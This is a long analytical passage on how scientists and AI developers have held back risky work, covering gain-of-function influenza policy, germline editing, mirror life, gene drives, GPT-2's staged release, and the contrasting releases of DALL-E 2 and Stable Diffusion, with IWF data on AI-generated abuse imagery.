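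Other estimates are much closer to the critics' range. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, gave an illustrative probability of about 3 in 100,000. The NIH commissioned a fuller assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, and judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents.

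Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3% a year. If a laboratory pandemic would be no worse than a natural one, research with a 0.1% yearly risk of accident would have to reduce the expected harm from natural pandemics by about 3% to be worthwhile. If the risk were 0.002%, a reduction of less than 0.1% would be enough. The experiments might achieve either reduction, but nobody has shown that they do. Lipsitch and Inglesby also object to comparing the research with doing nothing, because the same money could pay for safer influenza research or better surveillance.

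### US policy from 2017 to 2026

The review that began with the pause ended in January 2017 with White House guidance on the criteria such projects should have to meet. The NIH lifted the funding pause that December. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that the agency also added an extra layer of review before funding work that might make these viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of projects went through that extra review in the following years.

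The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument. Whether the virus came from a laboratory or passed to humans from animals remains unresolved. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) also mentions concern about US-funded work in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the pandemic one. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that required special review for more experiments, though fewer than many scientists had feared, and it won unusually broad approval. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), objecting mainly that the public would learn little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who had warned against impeding useful research, also welcomed it.

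The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write stricter rules. According to the University of Maine, the NIH then told grant holders that it would end its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, differs greatly from the pandemic influenza that started the debate.

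The United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 rules in July with its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The new policy covers any biological agent and is based on what an experiment might produce, whereas earlier rules relied largely on lists of pathogens. It bans federal funding for research meant to achieve, or with a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society. These include making an agent more transmissible, weakening immunity to it and recreating an extinct one. The ban would almost certainly have covered the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments and the CDC's reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

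If a project only "could potentially" have one of these outcomes, a new independent body has to review it, and the researchers have to change the experiment to avoid the banned result. Computer modelling is mostly exempt. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not apply to privately funded work, although institutions that take federal money must report such work each year.

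A researcher may find it hard to tell a substantial risk from a potential one before doing the experiment. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for years, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) warned that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

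At the end of 2026 the rules are still incomplete. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page states that suspended projects remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. NIH is separately planning to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, which go back to Asilomar. Its August draft (NIH, 2026) would extend biosafety oversight to all biological hazards and remove some requirements for low-risk work.

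### What the pauses achieved

The pauses stopped some experiments for a while. The 2012 pause lasted until the researchers themselves ended it, and the 2014 pause kept federal money from perhaps ten projects for up to three years. Neither reduced interest in the work for long. Lipsitch complained in Scientific American that the early discussion of these risks had "quickly stalled" while the research went ahead.

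There is little evidence that the pauses drove the work abroad. Fouchier's laboratory was already in the Netherlands, and the Chinese hybrid virus came before the American funding pause, so neither is a case of relocation. Restrictions could still push work abroad, because the United States is one of several funders and its rules apply mainly to people who seek its funding. A longer ban gives scientists more reason to move than a temporary pause did.

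Both pauses led to better rules, at least on paper. In 2011 the US government had no specific procedure for deciding whether to fund experiments like Fouchier's, but it had one by 2017. The rules came slowly and did not settle the dispute, as *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* acknowledged in 2023. The 2024 policy came closest to a compromise, but the government replaced it before anyone could see how well it worked.

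Most disappointingly, no one learned much about the danger itself. Biologists could test their fears about recombinant DNA on mice, but nobody can ethically test whether a ferret-adapted influenza virus spreads among people. However, governments could have collected far better data on how often laboratory workers become infected and which precautions prevent it, the questions on which Fouchier and his critics disagreed most. Ritterson and Casagrande, two of Gryphon's scientists, were still calling for that research in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), after the government's review had ended.

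## Human germline editing and mirror life: calls to hold back before first use

The H5N1 dispute began after two laboratories had made the viruses. In two other fields, scientists asked everyone to hold back before anyone had done the work that worried them. One is heritable human gene editing, or germline editing, which alters an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child and the child's descendants carry the change. A scientist did it anyway less than three years after the first international warning. The other is mirror life, which nobody has made yet. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

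### From the 2015 summit to the first edited babies

The gene-editing tool CRISPR guides an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. The cell then repairs the cut, often imperfectly, which can disable a gene. Biologists learned to use CRISPR this way in 2012, and within three years some were trying it on human embryos that could not develop into babies.

In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese academies hosted a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited cells until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had reached a broad consensus that the use was appropriate. In early 2017, a committee of the US academies was more permissive, concluding that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria.

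He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, told a small meeting in California in January 2017 that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that five weeks later he applied to a hospital ethics committee for permission to do it. Eight couples joined the trial, and in each couple the husband had HIV. He Jiankui planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. News broke in late November 2018 that twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, had been born the month before. A third edited baby was later born from another pregnancy.

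The girls had little to gain from the editing. Clinics can already wash HIV out of sperm, and the trial did so. In *Gene-edited babies*, the Chinese gene-editing researchers Wang and Yang (2019) reviewed the data He Jiankui had presented. At least some normal copies of CCR5 remained in 12 of the 19 embryos tested. Lulu still had one normal copy, so she was not protected against HIV. Both of Nana's copies were altered, but the experiment had not been designed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some Europeans, so nobody could predict the effects from people who carry that mutation.

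Testing could not show that an embryo was safe either. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, or edits different cells in different ways, and a clinic can remove only a few cells for testing. If a fifth of the cells carry a harmful change and the clinic tests five at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

The consent process for the parents was also poor. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* describes a 23-page, very technical consent form that did not discuss unintended edits. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* reports that the couples were offered treatment and allowances worth $40,000. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The sentence may deter others, but nobody can remove the edits from the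 children.

### Why nobody stopped the experiment

Ryan Ferrell, who handled publicity for He Jiankui, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. Cohen describes how some of them responded.

| Scientist | What they did |
|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford | Advised against the experiment, then urged him to get ethical approval; sent congratulations on the pregnancy |
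| William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist | Tried over several conversations to slow him down |
| Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who helped write the 2017 report | Objected for at least half an hour in January 2018, then assumed he had succeeded |
| Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company | Objected when told of the pregnancy and asked not to be kept informed |

By the time Porteus objected, the trial was well under way and one attempt at a pregnancy had failed. Kofler (2019) reports in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that the scientists who knew have defended their silence partly by saying they were unsure what He Jiankui intended. They also had no obvious place to report him. China had guidelines against such work, but it only later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. In 2021 a WHO expert committee recommended an international system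 for reporting suspect research.

Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, exposed the trial after finding its description in a public Chinese registry of clinical trials, where He Jiankui had posted it without telling Ferrell. An earlier entry might have allowed someone to intervene before the births.

He Jiankui's case was an unusual example of one actor breaking ranks, because he had consulted others, which is the usual remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Several told him plainly that he was wrong, but they each objected in private, and none had the power to stop him. Critics had described the bodily risks to the children for years, but the scientific community had not anticipated that so many well-informed people could know about a breach and leave it to someone else to act.

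### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited children, and suggested that five years might be appropriate. Laboratory research and treatments that alter only a patient's own body could continue. According to *European Scientist*, each country would voluntarily pledge to permit heritable editing only if it met certain conditions, including a compelling medical case and a consensus in society.

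Several prominent scientists refused to support the call. David Baltimore, George Daley and George Church objected that nobody could enforce a moratorium and that it was unclear how long it would last or who could end it, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had first shown how to use CRISPR as a gene editor, had wanted a moratorium in 2015 but now thought the time for one had passed. She told WHYY, in *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*, that she did not want to "drive people into hiding".

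The critics are right that a voluntary pledge might not have stopped He Jiankui. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped write the 2017 report, doubts that it would have. But the historian Benjamin Hurlbut, the son of William Hurlbut, thinks the report contributed to the experiment by failing to draw a clear enough line. When Charo asked He Jiankui whether he understood the existing principles, he replied that he had complied with all the criteria. Richard Hynes, who also helped write the report, says that claiming it gave He Jiankui any licence stretches the facts.

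I find it plausible that a clear prohibition would have helped in another way.

Scientists who heard about the trial could have reported him for breaking a definite rule, and he could not have treated a list of conditions as met.

### Companies and the ten-year moratorium

Companies began to show open interest in germline editing in 2025. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, announced a company that aimed to make gene-edited babies and told NPR (2025) that it would work "in the light, with transparency". The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes two more firms with similar aims, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio.

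For about ten years, Congress has attached a clause to spending bills that prevents the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. Companies could try to work around it. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Tie says her new company will operate only in the United States, but she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws on unapproved treatments as a possible legal route, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) from the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing.

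In May 2025, three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on human germline editing. One of them, ISCT, cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of cases in which editing would be useful and the absence of an ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). The three organisations repeated the call in November, after more news of companies' plans for germline editing.

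Waiting does relatively little harm in rich countries, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would offer something new mainly to couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease. Undark cites an estimate, based on 19 genetic disorders, of fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States. The need may be greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where there could be thousands of couples certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Some enthusiasts want the technology for other reasons. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that the only point of heritable editing was enhancement, such as making children smarter or taller.

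Gene-editing tools have improved since 2018. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, so the cell is less likely to introduce errors during repair. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. This progress supports the case for having waited, but it also gives companies a stronger argument for starting. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics now hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

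Laboratory work during a moratorium can reduce the known risks, but it cannot show how an edited person will fare at 50. Church told Scientific American that proving safety would take decades of waiting for edited children to grow up. The first use will therefore be an experiment on a child, no matter how long the moratorium lasts.

Governments can still change course before that happens. South Africa withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 research guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. It began a wider consultation in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

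### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

Immune systems rely largely on the shape of a microbe's molecules to detect and destroy it, and so do many of the organisms that prey on bacteria. A mirror bacterium might escape both. It could then infect people, animals and plants with little defence against it, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

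On 12 December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. They could not rule out that the bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. In a technical report of about 300 pages, they accepted that the risks were uncertain but concluded that countermeasures would probably not prevent widespread harm.

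Some of the authors who now opposed making mirror life had earlier worked towards it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell and changed direction after studying the risks. Her co-authors included immunologists and ecologists, whose expertise a laboratory might never have needed just to build a cell. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* says that the experts worked for months before reaching their conclusion. A small group found the danger before release, but only after bringing in people from outside the field.

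Meetings followed at Asilomar, Paris, Manchester and Washington in 2025, and organisers planned another in Singapore for early 2026. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have said they will not pay for research that aims to create mirror life. According to slides from a 2025 National Academies workshop, existing rules could not prevent or detect the creation of a mirror organism, and further controls could include monitoring purchases of mirror-image DNA.

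Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, thinks the alarm about mirror life is premature and opposes a broad moratorium on early research. He says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that a mirror organism "lies far beyond the reach of present-day science". Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A single mirror molecule does not pose the danger a mirror bacterium would, because it cannot reproduce.

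The 38 authors also want work on mirror molecules to continue. The disagreement is over where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in cells that builds proteins, could make long mirror proteins far more easily than chemists can, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. A ban on only the mirror organisms themselves would deprive medicine of almost nothing. Each earlier limit would block more useful research but provide a wider margin of safety.

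Zhu's point about distance does not settle the matter, since restraint is easiest before anyone has a product or career to lose. But the evidence for the danger is indirect, because nobody can safely test a mirror bacterium on animals the way biologists tested recombinant DNA. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to harmless mirror molecules, which would test part of the argument without bringing anyone much closer to creating a mirror bacterium.

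### The dilemma of public warning

Scientists deciding whether to warn about mirror life or gene editing face the same dilemma as the critics of the horsepox paper. A warning also publicises the danger, but if they keep quiet, a laboratory acting in good faith may continue work that leads to disaster.

For mirror life, the case for speaking out was strong. Silence would not have hidden the idea, because scientists had discussed it openly for years and some had public money to pursue it. The work is expensive and needs rare skills, so a few funders can do a great deal to stop it. The authors also had time, because they thought a mirror organism was still far off. The main drawback is that their report drew wide attention to the danger, which will matter more if the work becomes cheap.

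Warnings worked less well for germline editing, where He Jiankui knew the objections and had repeated them himself. The legal scholar Greely (2019) writes that He Jiankui expected to be hailed as a hero. The summits may even have made being first more attractive by drawing attention to a step nobody had taken. Warnings can persuade people who have overlooked a danger, but someone who knows the danger and expects to gain from ignoring it needs a stronger deterrent.

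Undark describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to control while people know little about its effects and hard to control once they know more. Early warnings therefore tend to rest on weak evidence. Such evidence is easier to accept when following the warning means giving up little, as with mirror bacteria, than when it means going without a valuable treatment.

### Gene drives and openness as a safeguard

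In July 2014, Kevin Esvelt, George Church and their colleagues published a way to build a gene drive with CRISPR before anyone had reported a working version. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but it would pass a gene drive to nearly all of them. A genetic change could then spread through a wild population, for example to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria.

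In an idealised population where the drive always copies itself and does the animals no harm, the share of normal genes is squared in each generation. If 99% are normal at the start, the share still normal after n generations is 0.99^(2^n), so the drive grows from 1% to about 72% in seven generations and over 99% in nine. A small escape from a laboratory could alter a whole species, including in countries that never agreed to it.

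Esvelt argued that openness would protect against accidents and misuse. A gene drive needs many generations to spread, and biologists can find it by sequencing the DNA of wild animals and design a second drive to overwrite it. A malicious user would have trouble hiding one, and accidents and misuse would be easier to catch if more people knew what to look for. Early publication also gave the public a chance to object before researchers committed to a project.

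Within a year, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier in San Diego reported a working gene drive in fruit flies that they had developed independently, so secrecy would have gained little time. In 2015, researchers from both groups joined others in recommending that laboratories use several independent barriers against escape, much as the Asilomar rules had combined physical and biological containment. The disclosure may have encouraged more laboratories to build drives, but it helped them agree on precautions while the field was still small.

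Esvelt later opposed publishing methods that could help someone make a pandemic virus, and he was one of the 38 authors who warned about mirror life. Both positions are consistent with publishing the idea of a gene drive early. A gene drive gives observers time to notice and respond, so early publication gave defenders information they could use. A pandemic virus can spread around the world in weeks, before anyone has a vaccine. No adequate defence against mirror bacteria is known, so the warning can help only if it persuades people not to build them.

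## GPT-2: the first staged release of a language model

In February 2019, the AI company OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but declined to publish the full version. At the time, AI researchers normally shared their models openly, so OpenAI looked to biotechnology and computer security, where people had argued for years about when to publish. Over the next nine months, it released GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, which began the practice of staged release in machine learning.

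### What GPT-2 could do and what OpenAI feared

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, and can write by adding one predicted word after another. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and learned from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could continue almost any opening with a page or more of coherent prose, though a good sample usually took a few tries. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It did poorly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

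OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected text, made the model's output easier to control. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, for example, it could write a review to match a chosen star rating. OpenAI also said there might be "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

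The company therefore published a technical paper and a smaller model with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters, but withheld the full model, the training text and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

OpenAI staged the release only partly because of the danger of this particular model. In an interview for Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a senior employee said staff also wanted to make a symbolic stand. He thought that if laboratories did not start changing their publishing habits while it still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered. Staff had also noticed that Google was describing generating "realistic, long articles" as an exciting prospect. They expected Google to publish such work in the usual way and wanted to shape the debate first.

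### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes; the two larger models, with selected partners only |
| 20 August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

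*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains that OpenAI wanted time to check the model for bias and plan for misuse, while the public got used to such systems. Anyone could download each version, so each stage made a more powerful model available rather than giving more people access. If something went wrong, OpenAI could cancel the next, larger model, but it could not recall those it had already released.

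### The evidence between stages

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result does not show how convincing the model's unselected output was.

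In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase, 0.19 points, made it more inclined to release the full model. That is reasonable as a judgement of marginal risk, but OpenAI had itself set the baseline by publishing the 774-million model in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million model released in May. The survey also could not show whether a generated article would change anyone's mind, or whether the model would save a propagandist money.

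To study extremist misuse, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not whether extremist groups, which already had plenty of propaganda, would use such models.

OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a website receives 100,000 posts a day, 1,000 of them machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 950 of the machine-written posts but also flag 4,950 written by people, so about five in six flags would be false. At 99.9%, it would catch 999 and wrongly flag only 99. Fine-tuning a model also made its text harder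 to detect, and publishing the detector helped anyone who wanted to practise evading it.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2, and by November it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases of anyone doing it. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A competent covert campaign would presumably have escaped its notice, so the finding is better evidence against widespread abuse than against abuse by a few skilled groups.

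### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several companies, including Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, trained similar models and held back the larger ones. Hugging Face was otherwise committed to open publication, and AI21 Labs thought the fake-news risk was overemphasised but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect. Other groups released their models without waiting.

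In May, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model trained to write fake news. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team published the training code and smaller models, and gave the largest to researchers who asked by email. Shevlane reports that Zellers vetted them by searching for their names on Google.

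Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google had given him free computing that he valued at about $43,000.

OpenAI's policy staff called Leahy the next day and explained the possible misuses in more detail. He became less confident but still planned to release the model. Then he talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm. But he argued that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's caution before then. Leahy changed his mind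 and did not release the model.

This is a rare recorded case of someone avoiding the unilateralist's curse by asking for objections first. The stakes turned out to be low, though, because, as *The Hacker Learns to Trust* explains, his copy was weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released.

Two days after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter model online. It performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests and better than the 774-million-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, estimates that the model cost about $50,000 to train and argues that if two students with no experience of language modelling could do it, many other people could too. But they had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it on attempts no better than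 their first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose a style, such as that of a conspiracy-theory forum. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist, and CTRL removed part of that difficulty.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because roughly four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something like the full model. By November, OpenAI was withholding little that the public did not already have. A staff member admitted that the copies contributed to the final release. The company said it had kept to its original stages partly to give others a complete test case.

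### Publicity, exclusion and exaggeration

Academic language researchers were mostly hostile from the start. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) listed their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract media attention. Some scientists also resented learning about the work after journalists, whom OpenAI had briefed in advance. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process in MIT Technology Review but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

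Any laboratory that withheld a model would have met some of this suspicion. To justify withholding it, the laboratory has to say that the model can do something new and risky, which sounds to rivals like a claim to a breakthrough. One researcher joked that GPT-2 must now be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

The more damaging complaint was that OpenAI shut out researchers. By August it had named only four partner groups, at Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Zellers and his colleagues asked for access and were offered an arm's-length demonstration of a smaller version, which was no use for their planned research, so they built Grover. Gokaslan and Cohen also wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it. Having so few approved users gave outsiders a reason to make copies that nobody controlled.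 *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly so that testers would not fear losing it if they reported something unflattering.

Zellers argued that withholding the model was the biggest danger, because researchers could not develop defences against something they could not study. Grover could indeed be turned into a good detector of its own writing. But Zellers acknowledged that a detector protects nobody unless websites run it and readers care about the result, and OpenAI's figures suggest that detectors were far from reliable enough to use alone.

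When people objected that others would copy GPT-2 anyway, OpenAI replied that it had expected this but wanted to limit how many could do so at first and give researchers time to talk. Jack Clark, its policy director, said that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create one because none existed.

### A harmless model and a useful rehearsal

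Much of the 2019 dispute over GPT-2 came from conflating whether the model was dangerous with whether staged release was worth practicing.

The model was probably not very dangerous. Nobody found a serious case of misuse during the nine months, when anyone could have used the smaller versions and, from August, a near-equivalent of the largest. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how cheaply the smallest version could be trained five years later, when much larger models were free to download. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark looking back on the decision that year. He compares it to trading in a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when. He also warns against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

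The staged release worked better as a rehearsal. Most researchers had to wait only a few months, and other companies took notice. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each held back at least one model over the following year because of possible risks, according to Shevlane. The release also showed how little one developer can delay others when the methods are public and the computing is cheap or free. But no partner found anything alarming enough to halt the next stage, so the release didn't test whether OpenAI would stop.

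### Harms foreseen and missed

OpenAI was broadly right about how language models would be misused. Fake news sites, spam, phishing and impersonation all became common uses of later models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its final report on GPT-2, also predicted that simple public interfaces would help abusers with no technical skill, and that schools would need ways to detect generated text. Both predictions fit what happened after ChatGPT appeared, although the detectors remained unreliable.

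The harms that OpenAI named in February 2019 were mostly things a malicious user might do to somebody else, and did not include harm to people who used a model in good faith. For example, in 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. OpenAI had noticed GPT-2's errors, but as a weakness of the model and not as something a professional might rely on. OpenAI also did not list emotional dependence on a chatbot, which was hard to imagine with a program that could not stay coherent for more than a page.

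Outsiders can find uses for a model that its developer overlooks. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a later model that matches images to descriptions, in stages, and its main worry was surveillance. Other people soon used CLIP to steer image generators, a use that OpenAI's staff had not ranked high among the possibilities.

### From downloads to hosted services

OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, as a hosted service from June 2020. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters, which made it much harder to copy. OpenAI kept as much control over users as a closed model allows, while outside researchers could study GPT-3 far more easily than they could the unreleased GPT-2. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, it described the launch as a step in "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and adjusting that system and the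 next one. The company could correct a fault after release, but the fault could reach millions of people before anyone noticed it.

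## Image generators: limited access to DALL-E 2, open release of Stable Diffusion

In 2022, two companies released similar models for turning written descriptions into pictures, but in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI gave people access to DALL-E 2 gradually and kept the model on its own computers. Less than five months after OpenAI's first preview, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and keep. The two releases are among the closest things AI has to a natural experiment on openness, although the models also had different training data and filters.

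### The two releases

OpenAI first gave DALL-E 2 to a small group of trusted users in April 2022. By 18 May they had made more than 3 million images, and the company started admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). Filters blocked prompts and uploaded pictures that seemed to break OpenAI's rules, while software and staff watched for misuse. OpenAI opened a larger trial in July and dropped the waiting list in September.

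OpenAI used what it learned from the early users to improve its text filters. It also changed how the system handled words such as "firefighter", which do not specify race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely after that change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

OpenAI had also warned in its risk document, quoted in the AI Incident Database, that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". Similar systems soon appeared, but the preview may not have been the reason, since the researchers behind Stable Diffusion were building on their own earlier work.

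Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* was more optimistic, describing a model "empowering billions of people to create stunning art". The company also started with a limited release, to just over a thousand researchers, but it lasted only about two weeks. A few days before it ended, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures, and reported fears that people would use it to make fake images of those figures.

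Stability AI released the model to everyone on 22 August. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) notes that "they released the whole thing". The model needed a graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers already had. Cujobay's *Stable Diffusion AI Goes Public* (2022) lists two safeguards: a licence that stressed legal and ethical use, and a filter for unwanted pictures, which users could adjust. A determined abuser could switch off the filter and ignore the licence without Stability AI knowing.

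### Sexual images and the attempt to count them

People soon used AI to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. "Nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, require no technical skill. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a Spanish case from 2023 in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging app Telegram spread thousands of fake sexual images of people at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. It is unclear which models produced the pictures, so these cases are weak evidence about open weights in particular.

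The link to open weights is clearer for child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to examine such material, calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate it. These models run offline, where no company can monitor them. Offenders also fine-tune them by training small add-on files, some of which reproduce the likeness of a particular child. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 customised models on a single dark web forum. One victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her 20s. Offenders have trained models on the pictures of her abuse and can use those models to make new ones.

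The IWF has been tracking AI-generated abuse material since early 2023, but its published figures do not all count the same thing.

| Period | What the IWF counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | Illegal AI images among 11,108 that it examined from one dark-web forum | 2,978 |
| 2024 | AI images and videos of realistic abuse | About 7,000, including 13 videos |
| 2025 | AI images and videos of realistic abuse | 8,029, including 3,443 videos |
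| 2025 | AI images only | 4,512 |
| January to June 2026 | AI images only | 6,310 |

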